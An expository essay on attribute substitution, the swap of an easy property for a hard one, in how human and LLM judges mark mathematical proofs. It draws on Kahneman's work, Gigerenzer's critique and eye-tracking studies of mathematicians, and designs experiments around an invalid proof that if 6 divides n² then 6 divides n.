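# Attribute substitution in human and AI judges of mathematical reasoning

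## What attribute substitution is and what checking a proof requires

Attribute substitution occurs when a person who has to judge a property that is hard to assess judges an easier one instead, without noticing the swap. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed it as the mechanism behind many errors of intuition, mostly about probability. It also seems likely to occur when people judge mathematical proofs, because establishing whether a proof is valid takes slow work, while a glance is enough to tell whether it is tidy, long or confidently written. Teachers and examiners have always faced this temptation when marking proofs, and large language models (LLMs) now do some of that marking.

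### The definition and its three conditions

Kahneman and Frederick trace the idea to a survey of 84 people at psychology meetings in 1969. Several of the respondents had written statistics textbooks, and most could easily have calculated the right answers. They still put too much trust in small samples because they did not use what they knew.

In Kahneman and Frederick's account, the target attribute is the property in question, and the heuristic attribute is a related, easier property that the person judges instead. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his economics Nobel lecture, illustrates the terms by asking what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. The true proportion is the target attribute. A respondent may instead judge how easily examples of quick breakups come to mind, but still give the answer as a proportion. Kahneman adds that such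 respondents understand the question and know what a proportion is, but fail to notice that they are answering a different question.

Attribute substitution happens only when three conditions hold together. First, the target attribute must be hard to access, so that its value comes to mind only with effort. Second, a related attribute must come to mind readily, either because perception registers it automatically or because something has just drawn attention to it. Third, reflective thought must fail to correct the substitution. Kahneman explains this third condition using a common distinction between a fast, automatic "System 1", which supplies impressions, and a slow, effortful "System 2", which is supposed to monitor them. The monitoring is usually lax, and it gets worse under time pressure or when the person is busy with another task. Consistent with this, Lee (2019), in *An indirect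 debiasing method*, found that tasks that brought the target attribute to mind beforehand reduced two standard biases in estimates of likelihood, but only when participants had mental capacity to spare.

The standard illustration is Frederick's bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Anyone can catch the error by adding the two prices, since a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Yet Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave a wrong answer. In the theory's terms, the hard question is which pair of prices satisfies both statements, and the easy one is what is left when $1 is taken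 from $1.10.

The puzzle doesn't quite fit the phrase "without noticing". The 2019 study *The bat-and-ball problem* challenges the idea that the error is unconscious, and the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd points out in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that people can often say they reached 10 cents by subtracting. This seems compatible with a close reading of the definition, because someone may know that they subtracted and still not notice that the subtraction answers a different question.

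Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball puzzle. Participants often kept the wrong intuitive answer even when the studies induced them to reflect. According to Byrd, close to half of the online participants stayed with 10 cents even after learning that it was incorrect.

### What it takes to check a proof

A proof is valid when every step follows from earlier steps, definitions or known theorems. In mathematics education research, proof validation means reading a purported proof to decide whether it meets that standard. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish this from reading to understand a proof, where the reader starts by trusting the argument because of who wrote it or where it appeared. Students usually read textbook proofs to understand them, but a teacher reading a student's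 homework has to validate it. Weber (2008) says validation matters partly because teachers must be able to tell whether a submitted proof is acceptable, and give feedback when it is not.

Applying this definition to a fully formal proof would be mechanical. But full formal derivations are impractically long, so mathematicians write proofs with gaps. One can picture a written proof as a list of statements A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ that ends in the theorem B. Some lines only introduce notation. Most of the others need a warrant, which is the reason that justifies inferring the new line from earlier ones. Inglis and Alcock take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Authors often leave the warrant unwritten when they think the reader can supply it.

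A reader checking a proof line by line therefore has to decide whether each line needs a warrant, infer which warrant the author intended, and evaluate whether that warrant is mathematically sound. Inglis and Alcock, who tracked the eye movements of students and mathematicians as they read proofs, call this a triple task.

Failing at any of the three jobs can make the verdict unreliable. A reader who does not notice that a line needs support will let it pass unexamined. A reader who infers the wrong warrant judges an argument the author did not make. In a study of mathematicians at work, Weber saw some of them fill a gap by trying examples or sketching their own informal argument, without reconstructing the author's reasoning. Inglis and Alcock observe that this can be reasonable only when the reader already believes the step. To reject a proof for a bad warrant, a reader has to know which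 warrant the author used.

Readers can also check a proof more coarsely by dividing it into large blocks and asking whether the blocks together imply the theorem. This is a good way to catch a flawed plan, but it will not catch a false rule inside a block unless the reader checks the steps in that block.

### An invalid proof of a true statement

One small example will serve throughout. The claim is that for any whole number n, if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n. (To say that 6 divides a number is to say that the number is a multiple of 6.) Here is a purported proof:

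> Suppose 6 divides n², which is n × n. A number that divides a product divides one of its factors. Both factors here are n, so 6 divides n.

The conclusion depends on the third sentence, which is false. The number 6 divides 2 × 3, but it divides neither 2 nor 3. This one counterexample disproves the general rule, and without the rule the proof has no valid step from n × n to n.

The rule does hold for prime numbers. If a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. This fact, Euclid's lemma, repairs the proof. Suppose 6 divides n². Since 2 and 3 divide 6, they also divide n². Both are prime, so both divide n. Since 2 divides n, n = 2a for some whole number a. Since 3 divides 2a but not 2, it divides a, so a = 3b for some whole number b. Then n = 6b, so 6 divides n.

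If 3 replaces 6 in the faulty argument, the result is a respectable proof, because the rule it uses is true of primes and its only remaining fault is stating that rule too broadly. (Undergraduates in an earlier study that Weber describes had to judge purported proofs of exactly this claim about 3.) If 12 replaces 6, the same sentences "prove" something false, since 12 divides 36, which is 6², but does not divide 6. How good the argument is therefore depends on a fact about the number that the wording does not reveal. The claim is true for 6 because 6 is a product of different primes, and false for 12 because 12 contains the prime 2 twice, but the faulty proof does not address this.

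When a proof's conclusion is true, a judge may substitute the easier question "Is the theorem true?" for "Does this argument establish it?" The judge might test the claim on n = 6, 12 and 18 and find that it holds, or already know the theorem, but neither shows whether the argument is valid.

An author can also change the example's presentation without changing its mathematics. They could number the lines, typeset the formulas cleanly, or call the false rule "clearly" true or a well-known theorem. They could also make the text longer by defining divisibility, working through several values of n and restating the result at the end. Every version has the same invalid warrant and no other errors, so a difference in validity cannot explain why a judge would fail the plain version and pass the polished one.

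The version above states the false rule, so the reader doesn't have to infer it and has no excuse for passing the step. If the proof said only "6 divides n × n, so 6 divides n", a generous reader could supply the correct argument through 2 and 3 and pass the step as a routine omission, while a skeptical reader would suspect the false rule and fail it. Both readings are defensible, and plenty of real disagreement about student proofs probably arises this way.

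### Judges, marking schemes and kinds of error

Markers are the people who grade such work, whether schoolteachers, examiners or specialists who label data for a research project. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to do the same job. Either may work from a marking scheme (also called a rubric), which lists the points to award or deduct for parts of a solution. Either may also have a reference solution, which is a correct proof for comparison.

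In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave 272 university-level problems to five language models and had 48 specialists grade the more than 1,300 resulting proofs. Where possible, two specialists graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. The specialists were told to give full credit to any complete argument, even one that took a different route from the reference solution. This instruction is sensible because resemblance to the reference is another property that is easier to judge than validity.

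People working within their own fields spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof.

Their scale runs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1, and a proof passes at 0.9 or above. A score of 0.25 is meant for fundamental logical failures and 0.9 for slips of exposition. Whether the proof about 6 passes can depend on how the judge classifies one sentence. A judge who sees that the rule is false should score the proof near the bottom, but one who takes the rule for a true fact that needs a citation might give it 0.9.

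How much an author may leave out also depends on the marking scheme. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two schemes for each problem. The first is modelled on an undergraduate course and gives marks for step-by-step derivation from the course's definitions. The second allows a proof to omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. A correct but terse proof could lose marks under the first scheme but not the second. The false rule about products would be an error under any reasonable scheme.

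A judge who passes or fails proofs can make two kinds of error, measured against a trusted verdict. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid proofs that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that the judge fails. Some papers call these leniency and harshness rates. Reporting them separately shows errors that overall accuracy can hide. If 80 proofs in a batch of 100 are valid, a judge who passes everything is right 80% of the time but catches none of the invalid proofs, so the false rejection rate is zero and the false acceptance rate is 100%.

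Where grades have several levels, researchers often report agreement as well. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ),

where Oᵢⱼ counts the solutions to which one grader gave grade i and the other grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the count to expect if the two graders handed out their usual mix of grades independently of each other. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the grades, so a disagreement of three marks costs nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa treats a mark too many and a mark too few alike, so it will not show whether a judge is lenient. For that one can compare average scores, although an average can also look healthy when generous and harsh errors cancel out.

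### Why validity invites substitution

Validity fits the conditions for attribute substitution rather well. It is hard to access, because the reader has to do the three jobs at every step, and a single failure makes the proof invalid however many other steps are sound. An overall impression is probably less sensitive to one bad step. Kahneman notes that people form an impression of the average member of a set without trying. If something similar happens with the lines of a proof, one false rule in a page of good algebra will barely change the reader's impression.

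The rival attributes, meanwhile, are available at once. Before checking any warrant, a marker sees whether the layout is neat, whether the solution seems to cover everything on the marking scheme and whether the author sounds sure. On Kahneman's account, the mind registers ease of processing automatically, so without trying, the marker also forms an impression of how smoothly the text reads. These attributes are plausibly related to the target attribute, since careful students tend to write both neater and better proofs. Such an association lets a substitute pass when monitoring is lax, as it may well be when the marker is tired and has many more scripts to read.

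This varies between readers because skill changes what comes readily to mind. Kahneman says, for example, that a chess master does not see the same board as a novice. A number theorist may notice the false rule about products on first reading, without deliberate checking. The validity of that proof is then not especially hard for that reader to access, so the theory gives less reason to expect substitution.

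Attribute substitution describes LLM judges less well. "Coming to mind" and "noticing" describe human experience, and it is not obvious what would count as either in a language model. We can still test whether a model's verdict depends on the warrant or the wording, for instance by giving it the plain and the polished proof about 6. The same test works on a person.

Meeting the conditions makes substitution possible but does not show that it happens. A marker might pass the false proof because they believe the false rule, which would be an ordinary mathematical mistake rather than substitution. The question is whether people and language models, when they mark mathematics, replace "is this argument valid?" with "does it look well presented, complete and confident?", and if so, whether the same features influence both.

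## How to tell substitution from sensible use of a cue

If neat proofs get higher marks than untidy ones, the markers may be judging neatness in place of validity, or they may be judging validity correctly. Students who lay out their proofs carefully probably reason carefully too, so a marker who checked every step and ignored neatness would also give neat proofs higher marks on average.

Some explanations that reflect less well on the marker don't involve substitution either. The marker may not know enough mathematics to find the error, or may have understood the question differently. The marker may also apply a different standard from the researcher's, for instance by taking marks off a correct proof for skipping routine steps, which untidy proofs perhaps do more often. Lack of skill is the hardest of these to tell from substitution, because someone who can't check a proof has little except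 cues to go on. If they know this and deliberately rely on neatness, they are guessing, but they are aware that they are judging neatness instead of correctness.

### When polish is good evidence

A cue is any observable feature of a solution that a judge might take as a sign of validity. Its cue validity is how well it separates valid from invalid work in a given population. Take 100 proofs, 70 of them valid, and suppose that 90% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones are polished. That makes 63 polished valid proofs and 18 polished invalid ones, so a polished proof is valid with probability

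63 / (63 + 18) ≈ 0.78.

For an unpolished proof, the figure is 7/19, or about 0.37, so polish is evidence in this case.

Suppose a judge accepts every polished proof and rejects the rest. The judge correctly accepts 63 valid proofs and rejects 12 invalid ones, which is 75% accuracy without doing any mathematics, compared with 70% for accepting every proof. But the judge also accepts 18 of the 30 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 60%, which is very poor if marking is meant to catch bad arguments.

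Now suppose that 95% of both valid and invalid work becomes polished, perhaps because everyone runs their drafts through a language model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of validity, 7 to 3, by the ratio of the two polish rates. That ratio used to be 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raised the odds to 3.5 to 1. It is now 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 3, the probability of validity is 0.70, and polish is no longer evidence of validity. A judge who keeps the old rule now gets 68% accuracy and passes 95% of the invalid work.

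Kahneman describes the same error in vision. Distant mountains look blurred, so people use blur to judge distance and overestimate how far away things are on hazy days. They know the day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly they don't. A marker may likewise know that every student now submits typeset work and still feel reassured by the typesetting.

A judge who does check proofs can also sensibly use polish to decide which ones to check more carefully. Suppose a marker detects 80% of invalid proofs and never rejects a valid one. In the original population, a polished proof that passes this check is valid with probability 0.95, and an unpolished one with probability 0.74. The marker could reasonably reread the unpolished proofs that passed. But once the marker has found a false rule that the conclusion depends on, the proof is invalid and its polish should not affect the verdict.

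### What the judge thought the question was

Researchers who study proof often ask people how convincing they find an argument. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue in *How persuaded are you?* that people can reasonably understand this request in at least five ways. In their everyday example, someone whose last three trains arrived hours late concludes that tomorrow's train to the airport is certain to be late.

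Their mathematical example comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who argued that a run of one million sevens occurs somewhere in the digits of π, because those digits seem to behave like random ones. Gowers called this convincing but not a proof. Undergraduates at four British universities and research mathematicians rated how persuaded they were, and could add comments. A person answering might be judging any of these:

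- The data. A listener may doubt that the three trains were really late. One mathematician objected that Gowers described statistical tests without giving their results.
- The conclusion alone. Someone who knows about track repairs near the airport will expect a late train whatever the argument is like. One student doubted the claim about π after seeing a formula that calculates its nth digit.
- The warrant. Here the person asks how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. One student thought that the evidence gave the conjecture "decent weight" but that certainty was unrealistic.
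- The stated degree of confidence. Three late trains may make another delay plausible, but they don't make it certain. The same listener can find the support fairly good and the word "certain" unacceptable.
- Whether the argument is admissible in its setting. One mathematician would reject a paper that argued this way, but would happily use the digits of π as random numbers in a casual computer program.

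The comments show that each reading occurs, but not how common it is. Some people mix the readings. One mathematician, for example, was not persuaded at all by the evidence presented but moved up a category on the scale because of other research on the digits of π.

Researchers can also misread participants. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos reconsider an interview with Bill, a 17-year-old who checked a statement in six cases and put his certainty in the "high nineties". The original researchers took this as a sign that students prove things by trying examples, but Bill may only have been saying how strongly the six cases supported the statement.

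This matters for the proof that if 6 divides n², then 6 divides n. A number theorist asked "How persuaded are you?" could correctly answer "completely", because the theorem is true. Answering yes to "Is this argument valid?" would be wrong, and substitution might explain the error. The difference between admissibility and the other readings also accounts for much of what I called a different standard above, since teachers, referees and examiners allow different gaps.

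Kahneman accepts that some apparent substitutions are just interpretations of the question. For example, a question about how probable it is that a basketball team will win can reasonably be taken as one about the relative strength of the teams. But he finds it very unlikely that educated people think probability simply means resemblance. His account also implies that people who notice they have answered the wrong question will revise or abandon their answer, whereas someone who understood the question differently should stand by it. Asking judges afterwards how they understood the question is therefore an easy and useful check.

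### The Tom W. study

Kahneman and Frederick proposed detecting substitution with a research design they called heuristic elicitation. One group judges the target attribute of some objects, a separate group judges the suspected heuristic attribute of the same objects, and the researcher compares the two sets of judgments. The design is modeled on a much older experiment from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which used a sketch of a fictional graduate student called Tom W. The sketch describes Tom as intelligent but uncreative, orderly, fond of corny puns and not very interested in other people.

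They asked 65 people to rank nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group of 69, who never saw the sketch, estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field, which is the field's base rate.

The average likelihood rankings correlated .97 with the similarity rankings and −.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimated shares were 7% for computer science and 20% for humanities and education.

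Kahneman and Tversky wrote Tom's sketch to fit less populated fields. If he had resembled students in the most popular fields, judging by similarity and judging by base rates would have led to the same answer, and the correlation of .97 would be weak evidence of substitution. They also told the psychology students that the sketch came from projective personality tests taken at school, and asked how often predictions based on such tests would be right. The median answer was 23%. The students relied on the sketch even though their own estimates gave them reason to distrust it, so ignorance doesn't explain their reliance very well.

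Using separate groups prevents one question from influencing answers to the other. Kahneman reports a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Similarly, a marker who has just rated a proof's neatness may still be thinking about neatness when judging its validity.

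To apply the design to mathematics, a researcher could ask one group to rate proofs for polish, a second group to judge their validity, and specialists to provide the trusted verdicts. If the second group substitutes polish for validity, its judgments should follow the first group's ratings even where those ratings conflict with the specialists' verdicts. The set therefore needs plenty of polished invalid proofs and unpolished valid ones. Even then, a correlation between group averages would reveal little about any individual judge, and another feature, such as length, might influence both the polish ratings and the validity judgments.

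Another experiment in the 1973 paper shows what can happen when a cue is uninformative. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of 100 people contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When asked about a person chosen at random, with no description, participants sensibly gave the base rate, 30% or 70%, as the chance that the person was an engineer. But when they read about Dick, a capable and well-liked man of 30 whose description gave no hint of his profession, the median estimate was 50% in both groups, so the worthless description had displaced the base rate. A marker grading uniformly polished proofs is in a similar position, because polish doesn't help separate the correct proofs from the incorrect ones.

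### Changing the cue, then changing the mathematics

An experimenter can learn more by changing the cue directly. In a matched pair, two versions of a proof contain the same mathematics and differ only in, say, layout. The experimenter randomly assigns each judge to one version and compares the pass rates. A difference can't be due to good students laying out their proofs better, because both versions contain the same argument.

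People should normally see only one version. Kahneman notes that people who see two descriptions of the same choice side by side nearly always agree that both call for the same decision, even though people who see only one choose differently depending on which they see. A language model can grade both versions in separate sessions, which makes the comparison easier.

Either way, the experiment needs many verdicts, because judges are inconsistent even without a misleading cue. If one marker passes the polished version and another fails the plain one, the difference may be only noise. In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) describe the lens model, a standard way of analysing judgments that separates the limits of the available cues from a judge's inconsistent use of them. They say inconsistency usually limits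 human judgment more than bias does.

Planted errors reverse the procedure by keeping the presentation fixed and changing the validity. The experimenter can use the proof about 6 by narrowing its rule to "If 6 divides a product, it divides one of the factors." The argument is then valid with 3 in place of 6, invalid with 6 even though the theorem is true, and invalid with 12, for which the theorem is false. A judge who accepts the versions with 3 and 6 but rejects the one with 12 is probably judging whether the theorem is true. A judge who accepts all three is not tracking truth or validity.

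Crossing the two manipulations gives four versions of each proof, and the rival explanations then predict different patterns. The pass rates here are invented to show the shapes:

| How the judge works | Plain, valid | Polished, valid | Plain, invalid | Polished, invalid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checks each step | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Cannot find the error, ignores polish | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
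| Checks each step, also demands full exposition | 60% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Goes by polish | 40% | 90% | 40% | 90% |

Real judges will combine substitution with sensible use of cues. When a proof is polished to test for substitution, the polishing must leave the mathematics unchanged. If the polished version supplies a missing reason, it may deserve a higher mark.

The last row still doesn't prove substitution, because a judge who can't check the proof and reasonably believes that polished proofs are more often valid would give the same results. Random assignment makes polish uninformative within the experiment, but the judge doesn't know that. It helps to ask the judge, after the verdict, whether 6 must divide one of the factors whenever it divides a product. A judge who passed the proof but correctly answers no had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. That is closer to what the theory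 predicts, though it could also be carelessness.

Another remedy is to tell judges in advance that the experimenter assigned the polish at random. Judges who were deliberately using polish as a cue should then stop. If polish still affects their judgments, deliberate use is a poor explanation. The result is ambiguous if the effect disappears, because the warning may also have led judges to notice and correct a substitution.

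### Is substitution real, and does it go unnoticed?

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1996) complains that labels such as "representativeness", meaning judgment by similarity, explain too little because nobody has specified when people use the heuristic or how it works. He also thinks they explain too much, because a researcher can find a label for any result afterwards. For example, a researcher can explain neglect of base rates by representativeness and overweighting of them by anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting value.

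In his 2002 lecture, Kahneman concedes that the early work never defined a heuristic, and he offers attribute substitution as the definition. This helps, but he also says there is no finite list of heuristic attributes, so the objection still has some force. After a marker passes a bad proof, one can always find something attractive about it. Researchers need to name the cue before they see the verdicts and say which pattern would count against them. This is easier with polish than with representativeness, because an experimenter can add or remove polish.

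Gigerenzer also thinks that psychologists have called sensible answers errors. The best-known example concerns Linda, whose description suggests that she is a feminist. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which breaks a rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman again defends his view by comparing separate groups. One group ranked by similarity and another by probability, and their average rankings correlated .99.

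Gigerenzer replies that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that in various studies some 20 to 50% of participants seemed to read "bank teller" as implying that Linda was not a feminist. When researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities, the error rate fell from about 85% to 20% or less. The drop alone doesn't show whether the frequency wording makes the question clearer or the logic easier to see. The dispute over norms seems less serious in proof marking, since no reading makes the false rule about products true.

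His defence of simple strategies is more relevant. Gigerenzer (2018) objects that researchers treated departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind rather than in the theory. The 1996 paper mentions models in which knowing less leads to more accurate inferences. The 75% accuracy above illustrates how accepting polished proofs can be a reasonable strategy in this sense if time is short and mistakes do little harm. It stops being reasonable when passing invalid work would do serious harm or when polish no longer predicts correctness. Substitution is a claim about how a judge reached a verdict, so showing that a shortcut often works doesn't refute it.

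The bat-and-ball puzzle may be a weaker example of substitution than its fame suggests. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* (Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues, 2020) revives an old proposal that the pattern of people's errors shows how they reached their answers. Impressions tend to produce answers that are nearly all slightly off, while calculation produces mostly exact answers and a few large errors. One participant, pricing 32 lotteries, matched the expected value exactly 25 times and made large errors on some of the rest. Another participant's prices were always fairly close to a consistent formula but never matched it exactly.

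By that test, subtracting $1 from $1.10 looks like a precise calculation with the wrong rule rather than a vague impression. This seems a fair criticism of using the puzzle as the standard illustration of attribute substitution. It is a weaker objection to the idea that judges substitute polish for validity, because the feeling that a proof looks right is an impression, much like the feeling that Tom W. resembles a computer scientist.

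Researchers also dispute whether people notice the swap. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared the standard puzzle with a control version in which subtraction gives the right answer, and asked people how confident they were. Those who fell for the standard version were less confident in their wrong answer than in their answer to the control. Machalani, Gallant and colleagues sum up the original conclusion as "Cognitive misers are no happy fools" in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, a report on a direct replication. People may sense that something is wrong without knowing what, but the standard puzzle's less simple wording might by itself lower confidence.

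Meyer and Frederick's 2023 studies suggest that such a feeling often isn't enough. In one, described in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, the researchers told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10. Others worked out the prices from a scaled-up version of the puzzle, and most got the same two figures. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices said yes, but three-quarters of those who had produced them did.

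Time pressure greatly reduced the number of correct solutions to the puzzle, but encouraging people to take longer made little difference. If something similar happens in marking, a marker who has already decided that the proof about 6 is sound may read the false rule carefully and still find a reason to accept it.

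## How people check proofs

A marker may pass an invalid proof because they never examined the bad step, or because they examined it and accepted it. Early researchers tried to distinguish the two by asking people to think aloud while reading. Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four purported proofs in number theory, and without help the students did no better than chance at telling valid from invalid. Inglis and Alcock, reviewing that study, report that the students attended mostly to surface features such as notation and calculations. Selden and Selden contrasted the students' judgments with the "remarkably uniform agreement" of mathematicians, but tested no mathematicians. When Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians in 2008, they were unanimous on only two. One mathematician dissented on another argument, and two on the remaining one.

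Thinking aloud is an awkward way to study attribute substitution in proof checking. Talking takes attention the reader may need for the proof, and it may prompt explanations the reader would not otherwise have attempted. Readers also can't report what they don't notice, which is a serious limitation because the substitution is by definition unnoticed.

### Eye movements and verdicts

Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research-active mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Each participant sat alone at a screen with cameras hidden beneath it and judged six short arguments valid or invalid, with no time limit. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump, taking in nothing during the jump. The sequence of resting points therefore shows fairly well what the reader attended to, but it doesn't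 show why.

The first four arguments were the ones Selden and Selden had used. All four are purported proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The fifth derives the integral of 1/x by taking a limit, and the sixth is a purported proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1.

| Argument | Main weakness | Mathematicians accepting (of 12) | Undergraduates accepting (of 18) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
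| 1 | Uses n for two different numbers and draws conclusions that don't follow | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Proof by contradiction, loosely written | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Goes from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without a reason | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Leaves definitions and properties of e unexplained | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Relies on a false general rule | 0 | 8 |

Inglis and Alcock regard arguments 1, 4 and 6 as clearly mistaken and the other three as open to dispute. On the three clear cases, the mathematicians accepted the argument in none of their 36 verdicts, and the students accepted it in 28 of their 54 (52%).

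The sixth argument closely resembles the faulty proof about 6. Its theorem is true and most of its steps are fine. If there were only finitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, their product plus 4 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The argument then relies on a false rule, that every such number has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. Every mathematician rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

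The students probably weren't judging whether the theorem was true, because the first four arguments share one theorem and the students accepted them at very different rates. Eleven students passed argument 4, which starts from "n² is a multiple of 3" and immediately writes n = 3m, which is what it has to prove. Only four passed argument 3, which a reader can repair by citing Euclid's lemma. Argument 4 is slightly shorter than argument 3, so length doesn't explain the preference. It contains more calculation, all of it correct, which fits Selden and Selden's suggestion about surface features. But with 18 students and four texts, other differences between the arguments could easily be responsible.

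The reading times offer some support for the same suggestion. Over the six arguments, the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the formulae, an average of 370 seconds for the students and 349 for the mathematicians. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, so formulae took up 45% of their reading time, compared with 55% of the students'. Since most of a proof's logic is in the words, Inglis and Alcock call this compelling evidence that attention to surface features is a major cause of students' difficulty.

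It seems too strong to conclude from the students' attention to formulae that they were using them as a sign of validity. The students also looked at the formulae for longer at a time, 433 milliseconds against 343, so they may simply have found them harder to read. They may also have been checking the mathematics. Confirming that (3m)² = 9m², for example, is a legitimate check, though it would not expose the flaw in argument 4. Evidence of substitution would have to link attention to judgment, for instance by showing that the students who spent longest looking at formulae were the ones who accepted the bad proofs. Inglis and Alcock do not report that comparison.

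The data on movement between lines are more relevant to checking. The mathematicians jumped from one line to another about 79 times per argument and the students about 53 times. Most of the mathematicians' extra jumps were between neighbouring lines, as one would expect if they were looking for the warrant that connects a line to the one above it.

To test that reading, Inglis and Alcock classified six of the eight line-to-line transitions in the sixth argument as needing a warrant. They then counted how often a reader went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at the transitions that needed a warrant than at those that didn't, and the students 5.0 more times. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The counts also appear, from their size, to be totals across transitions. If so, a reader who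 went back and forth more everywhere would also show a larger gap, because three times as many transitions needed a warrant as didn't.

The students, too, looked back more often where a warrant was needed. Perhaps they sensed that a step needed support but didn't work hard enough to find it. If so, they resemble the people who gave the wrong price for the ball with slightly less confidence than usual. Inglis and Alcock also describe similar evidence from Weber's later work. In 2010 Weber found that few successful undergraduates mistook a list of examples for a proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments, so they knew what kind of thing a proof is but failed to check one.

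### Do mathematicians skim first?

Many of the mathematicians Weber interviewed in 2008 said they read a proof twice, first quickly to see the overall structure and then line by line for the details. If they do read this way, they may well form an overall impression during the first pass, before they have examined any warrant.

The eye movements did not match this description. On average, the mathematicians at Loughborough first looked at the last line of an argument halfway through their reading time, and the students did so about two-thirds of the way through. One mathematician told the experimenters afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her recording showed no initial scan.

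Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos objected that such short proofs have hardly any structure to look over, and Inglis and Alcock accepted that theirs were much shorter than research proofs. Mejía-Ramos and Weber also had support from a large survey, in which 92% of mathematicians agreed that "it is not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) therefore repeated the experiment with real papers. Ten mathematicians each chose a paper they had been planning to read and read it as though they had to write a short published review. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and reading them took 17 to 65 minutes. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten skimmed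 by this definition. Five read more or less straight through, and three read straight through before going back over certain sections. One got stuck near the beginning, and another spent much of the time looking away from the screen, apparently writing notes.

Inglis and Alcock calculate that this result would be almost impossible if 92% of mathematicians skim. But the survey figure is the share of mathematicians who say that skimming is not uncommon for them, not the share of papers they skim. If each of the ten skimmed 30% of papers, the chance of seeing no skims would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they skimmed 20%, it would be about 11%. The recordings make it unlikely that mathematicians normally begin by skimming, but are compatible with their doing it occasionally. Inglis and Alcock also concede that "skim" may mean something slower to mathematicians than it does to psychologists, so mathematicians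 might count an hour spent on a paper as skimming.

These mathematicians were reading to understand rather than to check, which may matter less than it seems. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof for understanding and to judge the validity of another. The instructions made a negligible difference to their eye movements. This slightly weakens the case for improving marking by telling markers to check for validity, although people can look at the same lines in the same order and ask different questions about them.

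The dispute is also a reason to be cautious about markers' accounts of their own methods. A marker who reports checking every step, or ignoring neatness, may be as mistaken as the mathematician who thought she had scanned the proof.

### Missed errors and disputed gaps

The twelve mathematicians in the first eye-tracking study were unanimous about the three clearly mistaken arguments, but on the other three they cast 18 votes for valid and 18 for invalid. How reliable they appear as judges therefore depends heavily on which arguments one counts.

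Argument 3 is the terse version of the proof about 6, with 3 in place of 6. The seven mathematicians who rejected it presumably thought that a student proving this theorem should state Euclid's lemma. Some of the objections to arguments 2 and 5 were about style. One mathematician rejected argument 2 because the student had "most of the ingredients" but hadn't put them in the right order or explained them. Other objections were serious mathematical ones. One mathematician could not tell how the exponential function and the logarithm were defined in argument 5, which matters because some definitions of one depend on the other. Another thought the argument was "probably valid" but worried about how much calculus was left unstated.

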